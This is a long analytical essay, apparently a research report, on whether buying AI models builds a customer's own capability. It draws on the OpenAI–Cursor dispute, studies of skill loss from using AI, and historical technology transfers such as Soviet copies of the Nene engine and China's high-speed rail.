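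Cursor had plenty of substitutes for OpenAI's models. Those models handled only about 5% of its user traffic, Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Tunguz's *The Price of Entry to the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic increased Claude's allocation in Cursor on the day the news broke. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor for chat and some coding tasks, but not for autocomplete or background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

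Cursor also had its own models. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* says that Cursor started with the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained them further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in an environment that closely imitated its own product. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that a Cursor executive said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model had gone into the Kimi base. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot distilled Claude, some of Composer's skill may come indirectly from Anthropic, another of Cursor's suppliers.

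The next version, Composer 2.5, rivals OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in coding, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It costs $0.50 per million tokens of input and $2.50 per million of output, a sixteenth of the list price of GPT-6.2 Astra. But GPT-5.5 is an older model, so Composer could replace the OpenAI models Cursor already had better than it could replace the Astra models Cursor would have missed. Cursor also offered Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July.

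The cut-off never took effect, as OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal includes stronger protections on the use of its models and their output, but neither company has disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

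OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and that SpaceX might hope to rent it computing power, as SpaceX reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays these ideas but notes that nothing confirms them. The reversal fits Arora and Fosfuri's model, in which a firm gains little by refusing a competitor that others will supply. With Claude, Grok and Composer still available in the tool, refusing would have lost OpenAI sales without weakening SpaceX much. The threat may still have helped OpenAI get the stronger protections.

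### Sellers in their customers' markets

AI developers also enter markets that their customers have built. The coding tool Cursor relied largely on Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. By early 2026, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the AI coding tool market and together held over 70% of it, according to CB Insights figures cited by Brookings.

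Brookings expects AI developers to compete with their customers more often because the leading models are becoming hard to tell apart. If competition keeps the price of model access low, developers need profits from finished applications to pay for their data centres. After Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, shares fell significantly in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialised software and information to these professions. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, since most law firms and banks will still want an outside supplier to check software they depend on.

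A seller has a cost advantage in these markets. Suppose the tokens for a coding task cost the seller $2 to produce and sell for $5. Any coding tool also has $1 of other costs per task, so an independent developer must charge at least $6 to break even. If it charges $7, it earns $1 and the seller earns $3. The seller can then offer its own tool at $6.50 and earn $3.50 on each task it wins. The independent developer has to match that price, which halves its profit, while the seller still earns $3 on each task the developer keeps.

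Cursor had still reached $2 billion in annualised revenue when SpaceX announced its option to buy the company, more than a year after Claude Code appeared, according to Tunguz. Its owners then sold it for 30 times that amount. A customer can evidently keep much of the gain for some time after its supplier enters the market, especially if it can switch between several models. SpaceX may have bought Cursor partly to compete with Cursor's model suppliers.

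The seller also sees much of its customers' data, but contracts limit how it can use that data. Anthropic's contracts with commercial customers bar it from training models on their content. OpenAI promises in its *Education Terms* not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services, but its consumer terms allow it to.

A ban on training doesn't stop a seller from noticing which uses are growing. Invoices alone show which customers are buying more each month. In September 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of anonymised API use in which coding and related tasks made up about 44% of the traffic. But Cursor's success was public, so Anthropic hardly needed private data to see that coding tools would sell. Nobody has shown that Anthropic used Cursor's confidential data to design Claude Code.

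Brookings favours a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, so that a developer could sell its own applications but couldn't cut off competing ones without good reason. It doubts that Congress will pass one soon. European law doesn't provide this protection either. In *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, Constantin (2026) notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers that want to leave a provider, but not customers that a provider drops.

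## Whether buying AI builds the customer's own ability

A customer that might lose its supplier needs to know how much it could do alone. That depends partly on what its people learn while using the service and what they stop learning because the service does the work for them.

### Why it takes research to use research

Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that firms do research both to produce new results and to stay able to understand and use the results of others. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they named the second ability and defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Prior knowledge also helps individuals learn. Students who knew the programming language Pascal learnt LISP much more effectively than students who started with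 LISP.

In the 1989 model, a firm's new knowledge is

z = M + γ(θR + T)

where M is the firm's own research, R is its competitors' research, θ is the share of that research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from universities and government laboratories. Absorptive capacity is γ, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with M.

Suppose 90 units of outside knowledge are available, and a firm that does M units of its own research absorbs a share γ = M/(M + 10) of them. A firm that does 10 units of research absorbs half, or 45 units, and has 55 in total. If it cuts its research to 2 units, it absorbs only a sixth, or 15 units, and has 17 in total. It has lost 8 units of its own knowledge and 30 units of outside knowledge. A bank that disbands its machine-learning team because it can rent a better model will see the saving immediately, but may not notice for years that it has no one left who can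 judge the next model.

Buying the ability back is hard. Cohen and Levinthal thought that new staff, consultants and even acquisitions would be of limited help, because much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm's own routines and problems. In the extreme case, which they called lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer understands the signs that it should return, and the cost of returning rises as the field moves on.

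Gallini argued that a firm that can license a technology has less reason to do its own research. Cohen and Levinthal found that knowledge leaking from competitors may instead encourage research, because a firm must do some of its own to benefit from the leak. This effect is strongest when outside knowledge is difficult to use, and disappears when anyone can use it without expertise. An API probably has little of this effect, because a clerk can use a model's answer without any research department, and the seller keeps the training methods that a research department could learn from.

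A later paper also called *Absorptive Capacity* (Zahra and George, 2002) separated potential from realised capacity. A firm has potential capacity if it can acquire and understand outside knowledge, and realised capacity if it can also change its operations and profit from that knowledge. A hospital whose doctors have all taken a course on AI may have plenty of potential capacity but no realised capacity.

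### Three abilities a customer might gain

Customers who say they are "building AI capability" may mean any of three things, which need very different inputs.

| Ability | What the customer needs | What a bought service supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI well | staff who can set a task and check the result, the firm's own documents, a working model, time to reorganise the work | the model and the chips it runs on |
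| Adapting models and building systems around them | software engineers, examples and tests from the firm's own business, some computing power, ways of measuring quality | a model to build on, help with code, sometimes fine-tuning or visiting engineers |
| Training frontier models | experienced researchers, trillions of tokens of text, exercises for reinforcement learning, enormous computing power, know-how from earlier training runs | help with code, and answers that could serve as training data if the contract allowed it |

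Using AI well is a skill of its own. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people in the position of early-career knowledge workers studied a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model improved average performance, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at getting good output from the model, filtering it and checking it predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Customers can acquire this skill only by using models, so sales clearly build the first ability.

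Buying AI builds the customer's own ability if the customer's engineers do the work themselves. An insurer that writes its own tests of a model's answers can reuse them on the seller's next model or on a competitor's. If the seller's engineers write the tests and leave, the insurer has a working system but may be unable to repair it.

The first two abilities don't naturally lead to the third. If the insurer used rented models very well for ten years, it would still lack the chips, the researchers and the experience of failed training runs. Some firms gain part of the third ability by starting from open weights, as Cursor did.

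### What workers learn and forget

The best evidence that workers learn from AI comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* followed 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less experienced agents gained the most. During occasional unexpected outages, agents who had been using the assistant still outperformed those who never had, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, so they had apparently learned from it.

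Support work is a favourable case for learning from AI, because the same questions recur and workers can remember good answers. The AI assistant was also trained on the company's successful conversations, so much of what novices learnt from it was their best colleagues' knowledge, which the company already had.

Programmers learn less when AI does the unfamiliar part of their work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 people up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

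Within the AI group, the four people who had the assistant write the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 22 minutes and 65%. These groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so the conceptual questions may have come from those keenest to learn. The results are also awkward for Anthropic, which sells AI services, because Tamkin works there and Shen did her part through an Anthropic fellowship.

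Shen and Tamkin suspected that people would learn even less from coding agents, which do more of the work unprompted. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of computer science students, supports this. Agents made the students more productive but left them with a weaker understanding of the code, so they found it harder to extend. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 0.89 on a programming assessment, compared with 0.69 for 26 students without it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line.

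Losing a skill already used at work matters more than forgetting a line of code, which may not matter much because programmers also forget code they wrote by hand. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which doctors became substantially worse at colonoscopies after continuous exposure to AI. At the Polish centres studied, they found precancerous growths in about 28% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in about 22% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study only compared results before and after, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall.

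Managers can easily miss such a loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could request AI help. People who requested help did worse once it ended, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Predictions from people's assisted results overestimated what they could do alone, and a firm that judges its staff by their output with AI would make the same mistake. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Shen and Tamkin also cite, AI let non-technical staff do data science, but they lost this ability when the tool was taken away.

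Workers seem to keep learning if they still do the thinking. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, a university contest that prohibits AI, those whose practice had shifted further towards this pattern tended to do better without AI. Yao suggests this is because qualifying for the contest screens out people who let AI practise for them. If so, a firm could protect itself by occasionally testing its staff without AI, though few firms want to do this while the work is getting done.

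The skills at risk include those that AI makes more important. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart. They found that 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code, and that participants' attention had shifted towards directing and checking AI output. Checking code means finding errors, which is where Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind. Experienced engineers can rely on what they learnt earlier, but a customer that hires beginners and gives them agents from the first day may find in ten years that nobody can tell good output from bad, unless models are good enough by then to check their own work.

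### From individual skill to company results

Firms faced a similar choice when they first outsourced their computer systems. Han and Mithas (2013) studied about 300 US firms from 1999 to 2003 and found that firms outsourcing more information technology had lower operating costs elsewhere in the business. The saving was larger for firms that also spent more on their own technology staff. Weigelt (2009) found that US banks that relied more on suppliers for internet banking were worse at integrating it with the rest of their business. Both results fit the idea of absorptive capacity. A supplier is most useful to a customer that could have done some of the work itself, and relying heavily on the supplier weakens that ability.

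Some customers now use AI to do more themselves. In the consultancy McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said that their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it with coding agents instead. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) also reports that executives used to assume AI was beyond their own technology teams and now ask what they need to build AI tools themselves. This is growth in the second ability, but the customer has usually replaced one supplier with another, since it now needs the agents to maintain what they built.

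The survey found much less effect on profits. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller ones, the share stayed at 22%. Across all sizes, 37% of respondents attributed at least some operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, and about half said it had helped them develop new skills. These are respondents' own impressions, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Still, the flat share reporting profit from AI, alongside rising use, looks like a sign of potential capacity that firms have yet to realise.

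*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the gains from AI coding tools shrink between writing code and getting people to use the finished software. The study used public records and Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and produced only 30% more finished releases. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release didn't increase.

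The explanation they favour is that people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the code that AI produces and H is the human effort that follows. Starting from A = H = 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Doubling H as well doubles output.

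The seller can supply the AI (A) to every customer, but each customer has to provide its own human capacity (H) by hiring reviewers or reorganising the work. Two firms that rent the same model can gain very different amounts, and a seller whose own staff are a bottleneck may gain less from its model than a well-organised customer. Better agents could ease this limit by doing the reviewing as well. The data leave out software that companies write for internal use, where a customer would probably see the gains first.

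### One company that learnt to train, and one that went back to buying

Microsoft built its products on OpenAI's models for years before training its own large general model. Unlike an ordinary customer, it also had rights to much of OpenAI's technology through its investment in the company. Even so, in March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up Inflection, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million. In August 2025 it began publicly testing MAI-1-preview, which it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The model first ranked 13th for text in a public ranking of chat models, and Microsoft kept using OpenAI's models in its products.

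Microsoft had learned from renting which products customers wanted, and had gained experience running models at enormous scale. To train its own model, it still bought a team that had trained such models before. The team took about 17 months to produce a model that trailed the leading ones, working at a company with its own cloud, a large research division and almost unlimited money. This is faster than Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about buying absorptive capacity would suggest, but few customers have an existing staff like Microsoft's for new recruits to join.

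Apple moved in the opposite direction, from building its own models toward buying them. In 2024 it released AI features based on its own models and sent some requests those models couldn't handle to ChatGPT. In March 2025 it postponed a more capable version of its assistant, Siri, and that summer the head of its foundation-model team left for Meta. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. The reported price was about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of Apple's annual profit.

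That price helps explain why Apple stopped trying to match the leaders alone. Its earlier research still has some value, because people who have trained models can better judge and adapt Google's. Apple could try again if it keeps these people, but if they leave because the interesting work is at Google, it could face the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described, even with more than enough money to return.

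### Whether a country needs to build the models

Countries also differ in how well they absorb technology. Aghion and Jaravel's *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* applied Cohen and Levinthal's idea to why some countries catch up with the leader and others fall further behind. On this view, a country that wants to learn from foreign AI developers should keep some AI research of its own.

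In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains the most power, even if others invented it. This is because technologies such as electricity raise productivity in nearly every industry, but only after firms have spent decades rearranging their work around them. He rejects the common view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting its profits. In his account, the most important factor is a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs, along with close links between them and researchers at the frontier. He draws on Britain's early industrialisation, the later rise of the United States, and Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the computer age.

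Suppose two countries each produce 100, and AI raises output by 30% in any work that uses it. The country that makes the models uses them in 20% of its work and gains 6. The other country rents them for 50% of its work and gains 15, of which it pays 3 to the maker. The maker ends at 109 and the customer at 112, so the customer has overtaken its supplier without training a model. If the maker also used AI in half of its work, it would end at 118. Ding's theory therefore implies that a leading country should worry at least as much about slow adoption at home as about sales abroad, and that selling to domestic firms is one of the best things its AI companies can do for the country.

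One objection is that countries renting AI may not get the kind of diffusion Ding describes. The engineers in his account understood the machines well enough to modify them and eventually build better ones, which requires at least the second of the three abilities. A country where millions of people type questions into a foreign chatbot uses AI widely but has few such engineers, and the studies of novice programmers suggest that heavy use might even reduce their number. Renters can also lose access if the foreign seller switches off the API, whereas a factory that bought an electric motor kept it.

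The speed of AI progress is a more serious problem for the theory. The countries Ding studied had decades to adopt each technology because it changed slowly, which gave followers time to train people and rebuild factories. If AI systems began to improve their successors rapidly, as Kokotajlo expects, the developer could pull far ahead while other countries were still reorganising their offices to use AI. Some uses of AI also don't require diffusion. An agency with the best model for breaking into computer networks could gain a great deal of power even if no factory in the country used AI.

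AI might also reduce the need for engineers, since a capable enough model could adapt itself to a customer's business. Adoption would then be much faster than in Ding's cases, and countries with few engineers would benefit most. But those customers would understand even less of what they were using, and would have more trouble replacing it.

Ding's theory fits the evidence of 2026 fairly well. Firms with access to very similar models get very different results, and human bottlenecks prevent much of the gain. But three historical cases are weak evidence of what will happen once AI removes those bottlenecks. The theory also does little to help a customer country decide how much of its own research it can safely give up before then.

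## Past sales of advanced technology, and whether buyers caught up

Ding wrote about countries that put a technology to wide use. Other countries have bought foreign technology to learn how to make it, and some succeeded within a few years. Others have used a foreign product for decades and still can't make it. Two leading countries refused to sell their technology, and that didn't serve either of them well.

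### British jet engines for the Soviet Union

In September 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell ten Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union, and the following March it allowed fifteen more, according to Hansard (1948), the record of British parliamentary debates. Thirty smaller Derwent engines brought the total to 55. The minister responsible didn't disclose the price.

Britain was short of money, and Moscow hinted that it might withhold timber Britain needed if Britain refused to sell it jet engines. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the Air Ministry passed on Rolls-Royce's assurance that it would stay several steps ahead of its customers. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, thought the Soviets might be making copies of the engines in three to five years.

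The Soviets took about three years to copy the Nene, a jet engine they had bought from Britain. They had asked for the manufacturing rights, but Britain refused and supplied engines without drawings. In July 1948 they had only a prototype of the MiG-15 fighter with a Nene inside it. By October 1949 the aircraft had reached their squadrons, and their factories were producing a nearly exact copy of the engine in quantity. A minister reported in Hansard (1951) that parts Western forces captured in Korea came from copies of the Nene, some of which the Soviets had developed to give more thrust.

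In Hansard (1953), Duncan Sandys, by then Minister of Supply, estimated that the sale had cut Britain's lead in these engines by about two years. His deputy later explained in Hansard that Britain had been about five years ahead in 1946, but three years or less by 1949. Both men were Conservatives attacking a Labour decision. Labour members replied that the real secret was how to make an engine, which nobody could learn from the engine itself, but the fact that the engines were copied makes that hard to believe.

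The two-year figure assumes that the Soviets would otherwise have kept advancing at Britain's pace and matched the Nene in about 1951. They might have been quicker, because they had German engineers working on the same problem. *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine* (Sobolev and Khazanov) describes a plant on the Volga that employed about 2,500 people in 1947, 662 of them Germans. The plant had received more than 1,000 railway wagons of equipment from German cities, and a former technical director of the Junkers engine works had given the Soviets all the documents he had.

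The plant had people, drawings and machines, but no finished engine that ran reliably. It also lacked the German alloys for turbine blades. With a Soviet substitute, one of its engines lasted no more than 25 hours at full thrust. A larger turbojet, the 012B, ran for 94 hours of a 100-hour state test in late 1948 before a turbine blade broke. The Nene copy produced nearly the same thrust at two-thirds the weight, so the Soviets stopped work on the 012B.

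According to a secret British intelligence report reproduced by History Commons, the Soviet designer Alexander Mikulin tested his own axial-flow engine in 1946 and 1947. In an axial engine the air passes straight through, which is more efficient than the Nene's arrangement. Mikulin's engine broke down repeatedly, and British intelligence thought he had dropped it when the Nene became available and turned to a more powerful one. Sandys' deputy told Parliament he could find no justification for the view that the Nene had drawn Soviet engineers away from German axial engines. The intelligence report suggests that the Nene did draw at least one designer away from an axial engine of his own, though perhaps towards a better one.

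Without the sale, the Soviets would probably have had a heavier engine of similar thrust in 1949 or 1950, and a worse fighter in Korea. The sale seems to have made little difference after that. In May 1954, Soviet bombers flew over Red Square with axial engines that looked far more powerful than the Avon, Britain's new engine for airliners.

### Transistors and televisions for Japan

AT&T, the US telephone monopoly, gave its licensees much more help. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. In 1952 AT&T began to license the patents and held symposia to teach other companies' engineers. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) found that the transistor then spread much faster to other inventors and other fields of technology, and that the licences and the symposia both mattered. When AT&T later cut its royalties,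 the transistor didn't spread any faster, so inventors had evidently needed permission and teaching more than a lower price.

EBSCO's *Morita Licenses Transistor Technology* recounts that in 1953 the founders of the company that became Sony took a licence from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm. The company already made tape recorders, and its engineers had to improve the transistor themselves before it worked well in a radio. It was selling a transistor radio in 1955, less than a year after an American company sold the first one. By the time Sony got its licence, AT&T had taught dozens of companies, so other firms could have supplied much of the know-how. But Sony would still have needed permission to use the patents in the United States, its most valuable export market.

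AT&T lost little by licensing its technology to radio makers, because it didn't sell radios itself. The best evidence on how licensing affects the owner's own market comes from a 1956 antitrust settlement, in which AT&T agreed to license all its existing patents without royalties. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) matched AT&T's patents with similar patents that the settlement didn't affect, and compared how many later inventions built on each group. Inventions based on AT&T's patents rose and stayed higher, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version of the paper, Watzinger and colleagues (2017), put the overall increase at 17% and found that it came mainly from young and small companies.

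Free access to Bell's patents created new industries around AT&T but did little to weaken its position in the telephone industry, probably because AT&T's telephone companies bought most of their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. A competitor could use the patents for free and still have hardly anyone to sell a telephone exchange to.

RCA had more to lose, because it made radios and televisions itself. According to a recollection on an engineers' mailing list, *Re: Japanese Television History*, it still preferred licensing foreign companies to running foreign subsidiaries, and its Tokyo laboratory helped Japanese manufacturers with black-and-white and later colour television. In the United States, Television Digest (1958) reported that a 1958 antitrust judgment let companies license any or all of 100 colour-television patents from RCA at reasonable royalties. The jacket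 of Sobel's *RCA* (1986), a company history, claims that RCA gave away the heart of the American consumer electronics industry to the Japanese.

Japanese companies came to dominate televisions, but this doesn't show that RCA's licences were the cause. Japanese manufacturers were also good at making cheap, reliable sets, and European companies had television technology to license too. Nobody has measured RCA's effect with anything like the matched patents in the Bell study, so the evidence for the popular view that its licences caused Japan's success is much weaker.

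### High-speed trains for China

From 2004, China's railway ministry required foreign companies to sign technology transfer agreements with Chinese manufacturers before they could bid to sell it high-speed trains. The companies also had to put a Chinese trademark on the trains and transfer later improvements. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High-Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* adds that the transfers had to leave Chinese companies able to work without their foreign partners.

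Lin reports in *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* that China's two main train manufacturers, CSR and CNR, signed technology transfer contracts with all four leading suppliers: Alstom, Siemens, Bombardier and Kawasaki. The contracts covered everything from engines to signalling. Kawasaki's was worth $740 million, according to China Briefing's *On the Fast-Track*. Siemens built three trains in Germany and 57 in China, and trained 1,000 of CNR's engineers. It later bought components from CNR, which by then was planning to compete with it for contracts abroad.

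In December 2010, about six years after the first contracts, a CSR train reached 486 km/h on a test run. Fortune's *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train* (2013) reported that Kawasaki said it deeply regretted the partnership and planned to sue CSR's subsidiary for patent infringement. CSR and CNR have since merged into CRRC. In *Heading Off Track* (2021), ITIF, a US think tank that wants Western countries to restrict Chinese trains, puts CRRC's share at about 95% of the Chinese market and 70% of the world market. It also estimates that non-Chinese companies would have obtained twice as many US rail patents if CRRC's world share had been 15%, assuming their research would have grown with their sales.

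China was building its own fast trains before 2004, and a domestic prototype, the China Star, reached 321 km/h in 2002. But a new railway minister took office in March 2003 and decided to buy from the multinationals that China's engineers had hoped to beat, according to ChinaFile's *Railroaded Fast Train Technology Trap*. He expected foreign parts, patents and blueprints to let the network expand rapidly. Without them, China would probably still have caught up, but several years later and with a smaller network in the meantime.

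Economists have found good evidence that the transfer of high-speed rail technology helped. *International technology transfer and domestic innovation*, another version of Lin's paper, found that high-speed rail patents grew significantly in cities with companies that received the technology. The published study, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), found that nearby firms that hadn't received it also benefited.

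Kawasaki could do little to prevent any of this alone. The ministry was effectively the only customer in the world's largest new market, and three other suppliers were ready to sell. Refusing would have cost Kawasaki $740 million and left it facing a Chinese competitor with Siemens' or Alstom's technology instead of its own. Kawasaki was in the same position as the firms in Arora and Fosfuri's model, each of which licenses because it bears only part of the loss that a new competitor causes.

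### Western engines for Chinese airliners

Chinese airlines have flown planes with Western jet engines for decades, and Chinese mechanics maintain those engines. But COMAC, a state-owned Chinese manufacturer, still bought foreign engines for the airliners it designed. Its smaller C909 uses a General Electric engine, and the larger C919 uses the LEAP-1C, which General Electric makes in a joint venture with the French company Safran.

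In late May 2025 the US government suspended licences for some sales to COMAC in response to Chinese restrictions on exports of critical minerals, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US suspends engine sales to Chinese planemaker Comac* (2025). By then COMAC had delivered about 20 C919s, and 166 C909s were in service, Air Data News' *GE engines for Chinese jets from COMAC are once again authorized* reported. COMAC had no Chinese engine for its next planes, and Flying's *U.S. Blocks Sale of CFM Aircraft Engine to China* judged that China's own commercial engine was still years from completion. The United States lifted the suspension about six weeks later as part of a deal on rare-earth magnets, Reuters' *GE Allowed to Resume Jet Engine Shipments to China* (2025) reported.

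The Soviets copied the Nene in three years, but China hasn't copied an airliner engine in several decades, partly because engines have become much harder to copy. The blades in a modern turbine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal with cooling channels inside, then coat it. A Chinese engineer can cut a blade open and measure it without learning how to cast thousands of them with almost no defects. The Soviets had trouble with blades too, but a fighter engine that wore out after 100 hours was still useful. An airline wants an engine that runs for many thousands of hours and burns as little fuel as its competitors' engines.

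The sellers have also been careful about which parts they make in China. In 2011 Safran set up a joint venture with a Chinese company to make parts of the nacelle, the housing around an engine. By 2016 the partners had assembled 8,000 thrust-reverser doors, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). Making these parts has taught the Chinese company little about the engine's turbine.

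Access to good imported engines may also have weakened China's motive to develop its own, as in Gallini's model of licensing. Without the imports, COMAC would have had to wait years for an airliner or sell one that few airlines wanted, but China might have started on an engine sooner and put more effort into it. AVweb's *U.S. Resumes Sale of Airliner Engines to China* reported that analysts thought the 2025 suspension would make China speed up its own engine research. If they're right, steady supply had been protecting the Western lead, and the six-week suspension may shorten it.

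### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Britain spent more than a century trying to keep its industrial technology at home. An act of 1719 outlawed recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers, and later laws banned exports of textile machinery. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort between 1780 and 1843. He concluded that the policy grew more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' great ingenuity. From 1824, for example, a mechanic could legally leave Britain to build spinning machines abroad, but exporting many of these machines was still illegal.

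Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even insure it, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article. People were even harder to stop. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and helped build from memory a working spinning mill in Rhode Island. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes how France also got British workers and machines throughout the eighteenth century.

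A machine or a drawing was often not enough, and Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that foreign buyers also wanted experienced British engineers. Many British manufacturers opposed the export ban, partly because it cost them sales and partly because they expected it to push other countries to develop their own machines.

It's hard to say how much Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery slowed other countries down. It must have raised the price of British machines abroad, since buyers had to pay smugglers and insurers, and a mill without a skilled emigrant like Samuel Slater could wait years to find one. Britain's experience after it repealed the ban in 1843 suggests that it hadn't had much to fear from open sales. British companies sold textile machinery around the world, yet Britain remained the largest exporter of cotton cloth until Japan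 overtook it in the 1930s. By then a Japanese inventor, Sakichi Toyoda, had developed an automatic loom so good that Platt Brothers, a leading British machine manufacturer, bought a licence to make it.

### American satellites after 1999

In the 1990s, American satellite companies helped Chinese engineers work out why their rockets had failed. Congress feared that the same advice would improve Chinese missiles, so starting in 1999 it put commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for exporting weapons. The State Department had controlled them before, but The Space Review explains that control had been moving between it and the Commerce Department for most of the decade.

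American manufacturers then lost a large part of the market. Estimates of how much differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite (2000) | contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January to July 2000) |
| Los Angeles Times | global satellite market | about 75% | 45% (2000) |
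| The Space Review | commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |
| Breaking Defense | all space commerce | about 70% | under 30% (2008) |

CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites another figure, 63%, for satellite manufacturing between 1996 and 1998. Estimates for the years before the change therefore differ by up to 20 points, nearly as much as some of the falls in the table.

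The first two rows of the table also depend on few sales. If operators worldwide order 25 satellites in a year, each order is worth four percentage points of market share, and a fall from 75% to 45% means seven or eight orders went elsewhere. The industry's worldwide revenue fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. A slump lowers one country's share if that country's usual customers cut back most. The euro also lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar between January 1999 and October 2000, so European satellites became much cheaper for American manufacturers' customers.

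The export rules can't explain the whole decline, according to The Space Review's article, but some of its evidence is hard to explain any other way. After the change, no Chinese operator chose a satellite subject to the US rules, and Chinese operators bought European ones instead. Some European manufacturers advertised satellites as free of ITAR controls. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the companies that wanted the rules changed, estimated that the United States lost $21 billion in satellite manufacturing revenue from 1999 to 2009, according to Breaking Defense. That estimate depends entirely on what one assumes the companies would have sold otherwise.

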